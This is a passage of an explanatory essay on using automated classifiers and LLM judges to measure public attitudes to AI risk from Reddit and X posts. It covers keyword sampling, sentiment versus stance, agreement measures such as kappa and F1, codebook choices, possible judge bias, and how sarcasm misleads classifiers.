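# Measuring public attitudes to AI risk from online posts with automated classifiers

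## What does a classifier measure when it reads posts about AI?

Researchers, companies and public bodies sometimes use online posts to estimate what people think about the dangers of artificial intelligence. They collect posts, comments or videos from sites such as Reddit and X, use a program called a classifier to label each one ("worried" or "against", for example), and add up the labels. They may report the total as a percentage in a paper or as a line on a regularly updated dashboard, presented as a measure of public opinion. This method is attractive because posts are cheap and plentiful, and it can produce a new figure every week without a poll.

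AI risk here means any harm people expect from AI, from job loss and deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) to human extinction. This breadth makes results harder to interpret, because "people are worried about AI" can describe largely unrelated findings.

### From posts to a chart

In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) studied Reddit posts about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. They searched all of Reddit for six phrases, including "data center", "data centre" and "server farms", and found 966 posts in 455 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. They added 291 posts from four subreddits whose names matched the search terms, for a total of 1,257 posts with 149,621 comments.

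What a classifier measures depends partly on the keywords used to collect the posts. A complaint about "that monstrosity they're putting up by the reservoir" never enters the sample, even if it refers to an AI data center. Broader search terms can bring in posts that aren't about AI in the intended sense. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) studied how people make sense of AI in newspapers and on Twitter, using search terms that included "big data", "bot" and "autonomous vehicle" as well as "artificial intelligence". Those terms suit a study of everything AI can mean, but a count of attitudes to AI that used them would include complaints about spam accounts and driverless cars.

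Koyama and colleagues then removed posts about video games, short posts that drew little reaction, posts with no comments, duplicates and links to YouTube. That left 798 posts (795 in the paper's tables) and 102,328 comments. Some gaming talk apparently remained, since one of the most distinctive phrases of the period up to 2024 is "dc travel", which looks like players' shorthand for moving a character between servers. For counting opinions, I worry more about the removal of posts with no comments. Posts against data centres drew far more comments than posts in favour, so this rule probably removed more friendly posts than hostile ones.

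The team labelled the posts with an LLM judge, a large language model that follows a written prompt on which labels to assign. Two people with engineering backgrounds had first agreed on rules. For example, a post raising worries about water, electricity, cost or health counted as against data centres. The model, DeepSeek v3.1, labelled 246 posts (31%) as against data centres, 96 (12%) as in favour and 456 (57%) as neither.

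Those counts can be summarised in several ways, which give rather different impressions. The net score, the share of favourable posts minus the share of hostile ones, is −19 percentage points. Among posts that take a side, 72% are hostile. Hostile posts outnumber favourable ones by 2.6 to 1, but the comments under them outnumber the comments under favourable posts by 8.5 to 1. The comments themselves were not labelled. Each was grouped with the post it appeared under, so a comment defending data centres under a hostile post still counted towards the hostile total.

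Koyama and colleagues charted weekly counts over 86 weeks and report a widening gap between hostile and friendly posts. A gap between counts tends to widen when people post more, even if nobody changes their mind. If 31% of posts are hostile and 12% are friendly, the gap is 19 posts in a week of 100 posts and 38 in a week of 200. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI products, plots weekly shares instead, which removes this effect.

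### One post, three kinds of classifier

The article *Stay Tuned* sorts methods for labelling opinion into word lists, language models trained on labelled examples, and generative LLMs given a description of the task. We can compare them on an invented post: "I'd love it if Congress paused AI before it takes my job."

VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert introduced in *VADER* (2014), is a word list made for social media. Ten people rated each of its 7,500 or so entries, including slang and emoji, from −4 to +4. The program adds up the ratings of the words it recognises and adjusts them by rules: exclamation marks and capitals strengthen a score, "extremely" raises the word it modifies, and a negation within three words flips the sign. In the invented post, only "love" is on the list, with a rating of 3.2. VADER then scales the sum *s* to between −1 and +1 by computing *s*/√(*s*² + 15), which here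 gives 0.64. The program's documentation page *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 as the typical cut-off for "positive", so VADER classifies the post as positive even though its writer fears for their job and wants the government to stop the technology.

A model trained on labelled examples starts from a general language model such as BERT, which dates from 2018. People label thousands of posts by hand, and training adjusts the model until its output, a probability for each label, tends to match theirs. The model takes context into account, so "love" near "paused" can affect the output differently from "love" near "my new chatbot". The output also depends on what people labelled. For a post whose author would love to see AI paused, a model trained on film reviews labelled positive or negative would probably lean towards "positive", while a model trained on posts labelled for or against a pause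 would probably lean towards "for".

An LLM judge needs instructions, but examples are optional. With a prompt about whether the post's author supports a pause in AI development, a current model should answer "for". For the same post, a prompt about the author's attitude to AI would most likely produce "against", and a prompt about tone might produce "negative", because the author expects to lose their job. All three answers are defensible.

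The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit comments on the war between Israel and Gaza, compared two prompts on the same 1,057 comments. A carefully engineered prompt matched the human labels 87% of the time, and a bare request without examples matched them 83.6% of the time. The study also combined two of the methods by training a measure on an LLM's labels and applying it to 2.7 million comments.

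### Tone and position

Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording of a text is, whatever the text is about. Stance is whether the author is for, against or neutral towards a named target. In the four invented posts below, the target is stricter regulation of AI.

| Invented post | Sentiment | Stance on stricter regulation |
|---|---|---|
| "I lie awake terrified of what these systems will do to my kids. Regulate them now." | negative | for |
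| "Wonderful day building with my new AI agent, and a good laugh at the people who think it needs a law." | positive | against |
| "So happy the AI safety bill passed! Great work, everyone who called their senator." | positive | for |
| "This idiotic AI bill will wreck every small startup in the state." | negative | against |

An analyst who took positive wording for support would misread the first two posts but still get the right total, two for and two against, because the errors cancel. There is no reason to expect errors to cancel in real posts. Someone who wants protection would naturally sound afraid, so the first kind of post may well be much more common than the second.

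*Sentiment is Not Stance* (Bestvater and Monroe, 2022) compares tone with position in three collections of American political text. One contains about 20,000 tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming Trump administration, labelled by hand for both sentiment and stance. The correlation between the two was 0.44, where 1 would mean that tone always revealed the position and 0 that it gave no indication of it. Of the 5,876 tweets in negative language, 3,723 (63%) supported the march and expressed anger at the government.

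The second collection contained 7,146 short survey answers mentioning Donald Trump. The questions asked what made people proud, hopeful, angry or worried, which determined the tone of each answer, and the respondents' approval ratings elsewhere in the survey determined the stance. The correlation between tone and stance was 0.51. In the third collection, 3,660 tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the Supreme Court, it was 0.03. Three quarters of those tweets were negative, because his supporters were angry about the sexual assault accusations against him and his opponents were angry about the nomination.

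They then trained the same model, BERT, once on sentiment labels and once on stance labels, and scored both versions by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct. On the Kavanaugh tweets, the sentiment-trained version scored 0.95 at sentiment but 0.58 at stance, not far above guessing, while the stance-trained version scored 0.94 at stance. On the survey answers, the sentiment-trained version scored 0.88 at sentiment and 0.72 at stance, and the stance-trained version scored 0.85 at stance. A better sentiment classifier would have done very little to improve the stance scores.

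The problem got worse when the labels were used for research. Conservatives were much more likely than liberals to support Kavanaugh, as expected, and the stance labels reflected this. The sentiment labels showed no such relationship, and an analyst using them would have concluded that people across the political spectrum disliked him.

Word lists can also leave many texts without a score. In their appendix, Bestvater and Monroe report that VADER gave no score to 3,561 of the 7,146 survey answers, about half, either because no word was on its list or because the ratings cancelled out. VADER's F1 for sentiment was 0.78 if they dropped those answers, 0.66 if they labeled them at random, and 0.41 if they counted them as errors. A dashboard would probably show such texts as "neutral", and readers would think the writers had no strong feelings.

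These findings may not fully apply to posts about AI. Bestvater and Monroe's coders had to choose between two sides, which was reasonable because nearly every tweet took one, but posts about AI infrastructure often take none, as the 57% in the data-centre study suggests. Their work also predates LLM judges, which an analyst can ask for a stance directly. The analyst still has to decide to do that, and one who prompts an LLM for "positive, negative or neutral" may still get tone. The correlation between tone and stance ranged from 0.03 to 0.51 in three political debates, so the only way to know its value for AI posts is to label a sample for both tone and stance. Bestvater and Monroe recommend roughly that kind of check before anyone relies on a ready-made tool.

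### Attitude to what?

*Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a target as a person, policy, product or idea. "AI risk" can involve all of these except perhaps a person, and one author can take different sides on each. Here is another invented post: "ChatGPT saves me two hours a day. It's also going to put half my office out of work, and I'll fight the data centre they want by the river. But the extinction crowd have watched too many films."

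| Target | Stance of the invented post |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | for |
| "AI will destroy jobs" | for (the author agrees) |
| The local data centre | against |
| "AI could wipe out humanity" | against (the author disagrees) |
| A proposed law on AI | none |
| AI as such | unclear; careful readers could disagree |

The last row is the hardest, and it is the one that a headline about "attitudes to AI" implies. The term "AI" is itself ambiguous. Anthis and colleagues point out that on social media alone, it can mean the system that selects what users see, an automated account posing as a person, or a technology used elsewhere that people are discussing.

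The direction of the label also depends on how the analyst phrases the target. Pangtey and colleagues give the example of a tweet calling climate change the biggest terror threat in the world, which is labelled "favor" for the target "Climate Change is the real concern". Similarly, someone frightened of AI is in favour of the claim "AI could cause a catastrophe" and very likely against AI. A rising "favourable" line on a chart might therefore show growing enthusiasm or growing alarm, and readers need the exact target to tell which.

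Studies of Reddit show that attitudes to an AI product can easily be mistaken for attitudes to AI in general. Rahimzadeh and colleagues asked their LLM judge to label each post's sentiment towards the AI model it mentioned. Across their data, 38% of posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% by late 2025. This rise is not necessarily evidence of growing fear of AI. One episode the paper describes is a backlash after OpenAI replaced a model with GPT-5, and earlier research on the same episode found users who complained because they felt they had lost a friend and wanted the old model back.

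Posts about data centres create a different mismatch. When Koyama and colleagues grouped the hostile posts by argument, 43% concerned water and electricity use, 34% secrecy and contested approvals, 13% political calls for a halt, and 8% who profits and who pays. Some of these concerns fall under AI risk in the broad sense, but none of the four groups is about machines escaping control, and a person can object to a data centre's water use while regularly using a chatbot.

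### Measuring agreement

Researchers check the labels against human coding, in which people label a sample of the same texts by written rules. The human coders do not always agree with each other, and Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that tasks of this sort often lack a single right answer. The comparison therefore needs a measure of agreement that works between two people as well as between a person and a program.

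Plain accuracy, the share of posts with matching labels, is a poor one. Suppose that 90 of 100 posts are neutral and 10 express worry about AI. A classifier that answers "neutral" every time is 90% accurate and has found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the human coder and the classifier each use each label. The human coder labels 90% of posts "neutral" and the classifier labels 100% of them "neutral", so they would agree on 0.9 × 1 = 90% of posts by chance. Observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

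Now take a second classifier that flags 12 of the 100 posts as worried, 6 of them correctly. It misses 4 worried posts and wrongly flags 6 neutral ones, so it too is 90% accurate, but its kappa is 0.49. Other measures describe its mistakes more closely:

- Precision, the share of flagged posts that are truly worried, is 6 of 12, or 50%.
- Recall, the share of truly worried posts that it found, is 6 of 10, or 60%.
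- The false-positive rate, the share of neutral posts that it wrongly flagged, is 6 of 90, or about 7%.

Prevalence is the true share of posts that express a view (or of people who hold it), here 10%. The second classifier would report 12%, which looks close, but half the posts it counts don't express the view.

Lopsided samples also inflate agreement between human coders. Bestvater and Monroe had two coders judge the sentiment of 200 tweets about Kavanaugh. The coders agreed on 81%, but so many of the tweets were negative that much of this agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.30. When they judged the stance of the same tweets, they agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.95. The coders could tell which side an author was on far more reliably than whether the wording was positive, which is some reason to prefer measuring stance even before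 considering how well classifiers perform.

Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea but is calculated as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with more than two labellers, and when some labellers skipped posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report an alpha of 0.71 for three people labelling 150 posts.

Koyama and colleagues write that their LLM judge classified stance at 83% of the human "ceiling". This figure is the judge's average kappa with the two human coders (0.656) divided by the coders' kappa with each other (0.786), not the share of labels that were right. An overall figure can also hide a weak category. When Koyama and colleagues looked for common arguments among the 96 posts that the judge had labelled as favouring data centres, they kept 12 and set aside the others because the posts fitted no theme or the label seemed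 wrong.

### Two tests

All of these measures concern whether the label matches the content of the post. They don't show whether the combined results match public opinion. Even careful human coding cannot show this, because coders see only the posts that the search returned. That requires outside evidence, such as a survey of a representative sample of the population.

A measure can pass either test and fail the other. The sentiment labels on the four invented posts about regulation gave the right total even though half of them were wrong. Even if Koyama and colleagues had labelled every post correctly, they would still have been describing Reddit users, who, as they acknowledge, do not represent the communities where data centres are built. As an outside check, they compared the weekly number of posts with Google searches for "data center", and both rose sharply from 2025. The two groups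 therefore became interested at about the same time, but the comparison doesn't show whether the people searching agreed with the people posting.

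## How closely do classifiers agree with human coders?

To validate a classifier, researchers check directly whether its labels match the posts. They write a codebook of rules and examples for the labels. At least two people label the same posts separately, and their level of agreement shows how clear the task is. The researchers settle disagreements, often by majority vote, and compare the classifier's labels with the result. If they tune the prompt, they should use other posts, because a prompt adjusted to fit the test posts will look better on those posts than on new ones. They should report results for each label as well as an overall score.

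In Koyama and colleagues' data-centre study, the two people who wrote the labelling rules both labelled the same 300 posts. Four open models, which anyone can download, then labelled those posts, and DeepSeek v3.1 did best. Its average kappa with the two people was 0.656, which is 83% of the human ceiling, the kappa between them (0.786).

Kappas are easier to picture when converted into shares of posts. If everyone used the labels in the proportions found in the full collection (31% against, 12% in favour and 57% neither), chance alone would produce agreement on about 44% of posts. A kappa of 0.786 would then correspond to agreement on 88% of posts, and a kappa of 0.656 to 81%. On this basis, the two people disagreed with each other on roughly 12 posts in 100, and the model disagreed with either of them on roughly 19. That is about 60% more disagreement, which sounds worse than reaching 83%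 of the ceiling.

The figure is probably also slightly too high. The team picked the best of four models using the same 300 posts that produced its score, so some of its lead may be luck. The test also included few posts with the rarest label. If the 300 posts resembled the full collection, about 36 of them favoured data centres. If the model had found 22 of those, its recall would be 61%, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that classification was least precise for this label.

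The human check covered only the stance labels. To find the reasons for opposition, the team grouped the one- or two-sentence explanations that DeepSeek v3.1 had written for its labels, rather than the posts themselves, which were full of links and stray code. The same model then summarised each group. The finding that 43% of hostile posts concern water and electricity is therefore based on a model's summaries of the posts. Ten repeated runs produced the same four groups, so the grouping is stable, but people would have to read the posts to check that it is right.

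### What the codebook decides

Kappa measures whether two people apply a rule in the same way, but not whether the rule is good. One rule in the data-centre codebook is debatable: a post reporting that a data centre was rejected, "or similar events", counts as against data centres. But stance is the author's position, and someone who posts that news could be pleased or annoyed by it.

This matters because much of the hostile material is news. The phrases that drew the most engagement in hostile posts came from three stories. In one, the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on new data centres. Another was about a Wyoming facility expected to use five times as much power as the state's residents. In the third, the head of IBM doubted that spending trillions on AI data centres would pay off. The IBM story is about profits, and an investor who likes data centres might well have shared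 it.

The codebook is also lopsided. A post about a rejected project counts as hostile whatever else it contains, but a post about an approved project counts as favourable only if it mentions a benefit or pushes back against opponents. A more even codebook would count news of a decision for both sides or for neither. Koyama and colleagues do not break down the 246 hostile posts by rule, so the table below gives results under some assumptions.

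| Assumption | Against | In favour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 246 | 96 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 25 hostile posts are rejection news and become neutral | 221 | 96 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 50 hostile posts are rejection news and become neutral | 196 | 96 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 83 hostile posts become neutral, as many as the whole group about secrecy and contested approvals | 163 | 96 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Rejection news stays hostile, and 30 neutral posts about approvals become favourable | 246 | 126 | 2.0 to 1 |
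| 30 of the favourable labels are mistakes and become neutral | 246 | 66 | 3.7 to 1 |

The fifth row requires only 30 of the 456 neutral posts (under 7%) to change category. The last row is included because the team itself set aside some favourable posts as wrongly labelled.

Hostile posts outnumber favourable ones in every row, and 150 of the 246 hostile posts would have to be reclassified as neutral to make the two equal. So the direction of the result looks safe, but the size of the gap does not. If a second team measured the same posts with a rule that treated news as neutral, a reader comparing the two charts could easily mistake the difference for a change in public attitudes.

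The other two rules raise smaller problems. Any worry about water, electricity, cost or health makes a post hostile, and any mention of a benefit makes it favourable, so a post whose author welcomes the tax revenue but worries about the river fits both rules. Someone who would accept a data centre with a different cooling system also counts as an opponent.

### Which posts are in the test

An agreement score describes the posts in the test, which can differ a good deal from the posts in the chart. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) labelled 230,576 Reddit posts by whether they expressed trust in generative AI or its makers, distrust, both or neither. The posts were written between November 2022 and June 2025 in 39 forums about AI and related technology. The distrust is mostly complaints that the product doesn't work, such as a post saying that GPT-4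 is suddenly "working really badly". Fear of job loss or catastrophe could also count as distrust, but it makes up little of the total.

The design has several good features. Five paid online workers who had passed attention checks labelled each of 2,690 posts, and a post kept its label only if at least three of the five agreed. The team then split the posts into 1,558 for training, 223 for tuning and 446 for the final test, and took the examples in their prompts from the tuning set.

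They also made two choices that probably made the test easier than labeling the full collection. First, they discarded posts without a majority label. This left 2,227 of the 2,690 posts, so about one in six dropped out, mostly or entirely because people disagreed or failed quality control. The full collection presumably contains plenty of posts like those, and the classifier had to label them anyway. Second, they did not sample at random. To avoid paying people to read thousands of irrelevant posts, they had two other language models label 5,000 posts, kept those on which the models agreed, and sampled so that about 80% would express trust or distrust. This was a sensible way to save money, but it left out posts that were hard for the models to label.

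The best performer was GPT-5.1, with no examples in its prompt. It scored a weighted F1 of 0.80, meaning an average of the F1 for each label that gives more weight to labels with more posts. The separate results look like this:

| Label | Share of hand-labelled posts | Share of all posts, as labelled by GPT-5.1 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | 44% | 26% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
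| Trust | 36% | 31% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Neither | 17% | 41% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 3% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The model is good at the two labels that dominate the test and poor at "neither", the largest label in the full collection. It labelled about 80% of the test posts correctly. With the same recall for each label but the full collection's mix of labels, it would get about 76% right. It does even worse on "both", finding only about one in seven of the posts that expressed mixed feelings, so the finding that 1% of posts are ambivalent is nearly useless as an estimate of how many people have mixed feelings about AI. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, the press release for the study, gives the 31%, 26%, 41% and 1% without these error rates.

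Wass, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era*, went further in balancing their test. They collected English-language posts on X from 2023 that mentioned both AI and health, and asked whether each post was positive, negative or neutral towards AI, and whether it agreed that AI in health is safe, useful, trustworthy, respectful of privacy, ethical and of good quality. For each of the seven questions, researchers labelled 150 posts, 50 per answer. These posts came from outside the study period, but the team also used them to choose the best of four prompt styles, which again makes the reported scores a little optimistic.

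Splitting the test posts equally among the possible answers gives rare answers enough posts to test. But it also made a third of the test posts on overall sentiment negative, while the model labeled only 9% of the full collection negative, so the precision measured in the test will not apply to the chart.

Before starting, Wass and colleagues set a pass mark of 0.6 for weighted F1. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, passed on all seven questions, with scores from 0.61 for trustworthiness to 0.71 for sentiment. GPT-4 scored higher on every question, from 0.63 to 0.79, but the team used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label all 388,009 posts because it was cheaper. With only 150 posts per question, the scores are uncertain, and for safety, trustworthiness, privacy and ethics the 95% confidence interval extends below the pass mark.

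Those intervals are about 15 to 18 points wide. The interval for the headline result, that 65.26% of posts were positive, is only 65.11% to 65.4%, because it accounts for the number of posts but not the chance that the model mislabelled them. Readers could easily mistake this narrow interval for a precise measure of opinion.

The same team also reported that 84% of posts contained optimism. They labeled emotions with a different model, Emollama-7b, because it had beaten ChatGPT and GPT-4 in an earlier benchmark. That benchmark used other tweets. It is some evidence that the labels are accurate, but health AI posts include a lot of marketing, and companies usually sound optimistic when they announce products.

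### What "as good as a human" means

Wass and colleagues leave formal checks of agreement between human coders to future work. Without those checks, it is unclear whether the score of 0.61 for trustworthiness is poor or is decent for an ambiguous question. The researchers suspect the question is ambiguous, because even experts don't agree on a definition of trust in AI.

The Reddit study of trust shows more clearly how much human coders can disagree. Its five coders had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.42. On average, a coder chose the label that won the vote 77% of the time, with the coder's own vote counted. GPT-5.1 matched the winning label about 80% of the time without having a vote, so it did slightly better than a typical coder.

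A classifier can agree with human coders more often than they agree with each other, because individual coders make mistakes. Suppose two coders answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree with each other on 82% of posts, but a perfect classifier would agree with each of them on 90%. Agreement between two coders is therefore not a true ceiling on a classifier's agreement with them, although it is often called one.

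Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues tested a model against individual people more formally. In *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) they studied online discussions among American students about subjects such as electing the president by popular vote and taxing wealth. The subjects have nothing to do with AI, but the method would work for any stance. Four graduate students each labelled 40 statements as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2) the proposal under discussion. The researchers then ran what they call a leave-one-rater-out test:

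1. Set aside one of the four people.
2. Average the labels of the other three. If they chose 2, 2 and 1, the average is 1.67.
3. Measure how far the fourth person's label is from that average, and how far the model's is. A person who chose 1 is 0.67 away, and a model that chose 2 is 0.33 away, so the model wins.
4. Repeat for each person and each statement, which gives 160 comparisons.

The model, GPT-4o, was closer in 36 comparisons, the person was closer in 10, and 114 were ties. Goyal and colleagues report that the model matched or beat the person 94% of the time. The person also matched or beat the model 78% of the time, and both figures are high because most comparisons were ties. The model still had a real advantage in the rest, and this holds when each statement counts once. The model did better on 21 statements and the people on 4, with 15 ties.

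The test may favour a model that labels hard statements "neutral". If the other three people choose 2, 2 and 0, their average is 1.33, which is closer to "neutral" (1) than to "support" (2), even though two of them chose "support" and nobody chose "neutral". A model could therefore win comparisons by choosing "neutral" while undercounting people with a definite view. Checking how often the model matches the majority label would reveal this problem.

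The bigger difficulty is that the standard a classifier has to meet depends on which people it is compared with. The four students had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.397 and agreed unanimously on only 15 of the 40 statements, so it is not very hard for a classifier to predict the other students' labels better than one of them does. The data-centre study had only two coders, so the equivalent comparison treats one coder's labels as correct and scores the other coder and the model against them. The other coder reaches a kappa of 0.786, higher than DeepSeek v3.1's 0.656.

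The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from the human coders. Two engineers who had debated and agreed on shared rules set a higher standard for a classifier to match than four students working alone. An unscrupulous company could make its classifier look "as good as a human" by writing a vaguer codebook, because the human coders would then agree with each other less often.

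A claim that a classifier matches human coders should therefore be reported with how closely the coders agree with each other. When they agree closely, a model that matches them is usually right about what a post says. When they agree only moderately, the model's reading is about as defensible as one more person's, on posts that people interpret in several ways. Goyal and colleagues conclude that such labels are usable for group averages but shouldn't be relied on for individual statements. That seems right, provided that the model's errors don't lean in one direction.

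### Do newer models score higher?

Pessianzadeh and colleagues tested 31 combinations of model and method, and the top scores were close. GPT-5.1 reached 0.80, and GPT-5.2, released a month later in December 2025, reached 0.79. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, reached 0.80 when its prompt included examples. RoBERTa, a 2019 model that the team trained on their hand-labelled posts, reached 0.77. With 446 test posts, the margin of error is around 0.04, which is too large to rank these four models. GPT-4.1 scored lower than its smaller version.

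A plateau like this suggests that the labels now limit the scores more than the models do. The coders' votes can be used to estimate that limit. Three of the five coders chose the winning label on 39% of the posts the team kept, four did on 36%, and all five did on 25%. If those splits reflect how people in general would vote, 60% of people would choose the winning label for a three-vote post. A new panel of five would then give the same majority label to about 68% of the three-vote posts, 94% of the four-vote posts and all of the unanimous ones. Overall, it would reproduce about 85% of the labels, and GPT-5.1 is already close to that at 80%.

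Stronger models have come out since and may well score a few points higher. But a model that scored far above 85% on this test would mostly be predicting how five particular people happened to split.

Other recent results fit this pattern. In the health study, switching from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4 raised the score for safety from 0.64 to 0.79, but for trustworthiness only from 0.61 to 0.63. In the 2026 study of Reddit comments on Israel and Gaza, where most people who take a side do so plainly, an engineered prompt reached 87% accuracy. DeepSeek v3.1's 0.656 is a kappa, which is lower than accuracy on the same labels, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

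In the trust study, fears that AI intends harm were harder to label than complaints that it doesn't work. Pessianzadeh and colleagues asked coders which of 13 dimensions explained the trust or distrust in a post. At least one coder chose "malevolence", the belief that generative AI has harmful intent, on 332 posts, but a majority chose it on only 60. Measured against the majority label, the best F1 among the results they highlight was 0.55 for malevolence and 0.80 for unreliability. Across the 13 dimensions, models did better on those that coders more often chose together, with a correlation of 0.83. The classifiers are usable for counting posts about chatbots that don't work, but counting posts about AI that intends harm needs a better codebook first.

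### Does the judge's own leaning shift the labels?

An LLM judge has tendencies from its training that might affect how it labels posts about AI. In the trust study, about half the posts came from forums devoted to ChatGPT and OpenAI, and the judge, GPT-5.1, is an OpenAI model.

Research on political texts gives reason to worry that LLMs can show bias where human coders do not. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated on language models an experiment that others had run on human coders, attaching different party names to the same political statements. The party name had changed how human coders coded a statement only when the party was extreme, but it affected some of the models with moderate parties too.

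The errors in the trust study offer a rough check for bias towards AI. A classifier that favoured its maker's products should mislabel distrust as trust more often than the reverse. GPT-5.1 instead labelled eight trusting posts as distrustful and one distrustful post as trusting. If both mistakes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. GPT-5.1 also labelled posts that expressed both feelings as distrustful slightly more often (7) than as trusting (5).

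There is no sign that the classifier reads posts as too favourable to AI, and it may lean slightly towards reading them as complaints. But nine errors are few, and the check could miss a bias in two ways. Two other language models helped choose the test posts, so a bias shared by all such models could have kept out the posts that would reveal it. The human labels may also be biased. If the coders were unusually fond of chatbots, an unbiased classifier would seem too negative by comparison.

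The party-name experiment adapts easily to AI. A researcher would take a thousand posts whose meaning doesn't depend on the product, such as "X keeps making things up and nobody at the company cares", and make copies that differ only in the name: ChatGPT, a rival chatbot, and a product with no AI in it. Judges from several companies would label every copy. If 50 labels changed when a rival's name replaced ChatGPT, an unbiased judge should make about 25 more favourable and 25 less. A split of 35 to 15 would be unlikely to arise by chance, and if only OpenAI's judges showed it, their connection to ChatGPT would probably be the cause.

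That design detects loyalty to a brand. Detecting a leaning about AI risk itself requires paired posts that are equally forceful but take opposite sides, such as one calling extinction a serious danger and one calling it a fantasy, with human labels for both. If the judge marked the worried post "neutral" more often than the dismissive one, it would undercount worry on every chart that used its labels. The human coders should also state their own views on AI. Pessianzadeh and colleagues asked their coders how much they trusted language models, so they could compare the labels of trusting and sceptical coders.

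## How do sarcasm and irony mislead classifiers?

Even an unbiased classifier can get an author's position backwards when the author doesn't mean the words literally. An invented example is "Brilliant, another data centre. Exactly what our river needed." The wording is positive, but almost anyone would take the author to be against the data centre.

Verbal irony means saying one thing and meaning another, usually the opposite. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) distinguishes it from situational irony, where events turn out contrary to expectation. A post reporting that an AI safety conference's chatbot sent everyone to the wrong building describes situational irony, but its author may mean it literally. Sarcasm is verbal irony that criticises someone or something, often with contempt. Researchers use "irony" and "sarcasm" loosely,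 and many datasets mix the two.

To understand the river post, a reader has to compare its literal meaning with the facts that data centres can use a lot of water and that people who live by a river seldom welcome this. Other posts can't be understood without the thread. Song and colleagues give the example of "Yeah, right", which can be agreement or dismissal depending on what came before. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection*, discuss a tweet complaining that "it" wastes electricity and water, and that golf courses waste water too. Under the topic of nuclear energy, they take "it" to mean nuclear power and the tweet's writer to be against it. In a thread about AI data centres, the remark about golf courses could just as well be a defence of AI, on the grounds that it isn't alone in wasting water.

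Sometimes a reader can tell whether a post is sarcastic only by knowing who wrote it. "Can't wait for AI to do my job" is probably sincere from someone who posts every day about automating spreadsheets, and probably bitter from an illustrator who has just lost a client. Signals of sarcasm also differ between groups. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), a switch from standard English into Pidgin can itself mark sarcasm in Nigerian public discussion. A coder from elsewhere would probably miss it.

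### Irony the author meant and irony the reader sees

Readers can miss sarcasm that an author intended or see sarcasm where none was intended. Two older datasets use authors' own labels, so researchers can estimate how often these misreadings happen.

Reddit users often end a sarcastic comment with "/s". Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used this marker to build SARC, a collection of 533 million Reddit comments, of which about 1.3 million (0.25%) carry it. They included only commenters who had already shown that they knew the convention. They read 500 of the unmarked comments in context and found that 10 (2%) were clearly sarcastic. So even among people who knew the marker, unmarked sarcasm was about eight times as common as marked sarcasm, though with so few sarcastic comments in the sample, the true ratio could be anywhere from about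 4 to 15. The ratio is probably higher in ordinary threads, because the team had removed all replies to sarcastic comments, where people tend to joke back without using the marker.

For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones of their own, with an explanation of the sarcasm and a sincere rewording. This gave 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 sincere ones. Three outside readers labelled a portion of the tweets, and their majority label scored an F1 of only 0.616 against the users' own labels. The best sarcasm-detection programs of the time, which predate LLM judges, had scored up to 0.874 on earlier collections, but none scored above 0.364 on these tweets.

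Not all of this sarcasm would distort an opinion count. A linguist sorted the 777 tweets and found 324 that criticised someone and 82 that mocked someone while pretending to support them. Another 245 were ironic without an obvious victim, such as one that said staring into the fridge and never deciding what to eat was a cool way to diet. A classifier that took that tweet literally would do little harm to the count.

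The right standard for measuring stance is the author's intention, but human coders can label only the irony they notice. If both the coders and the classifier miss a joke, the post counts as correctly classified in validation. Irony as readers perceive it is the better standard for other questions, such as whether a post will alarm them.

### How well language models do

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 low-cost models on 1,000 synthetic posts about academic research. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and the tested models sorted them into sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral question or statement of procedure. A post was included only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. Haman then checked all the labels by eye.

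On the half of the posts that was split equally among the five labels, average recall was between 93% and 96% for the four sincere labels and 52% for sarcasm. A quarter of the models found 14% of the sarcastic posts or fewer, while another quarter found over 92%. One sarcastic post enthusiastically praised a trial in which a mindfulness exercise had raised students' scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Of the 59 models, 48 labelled it genuine praise.

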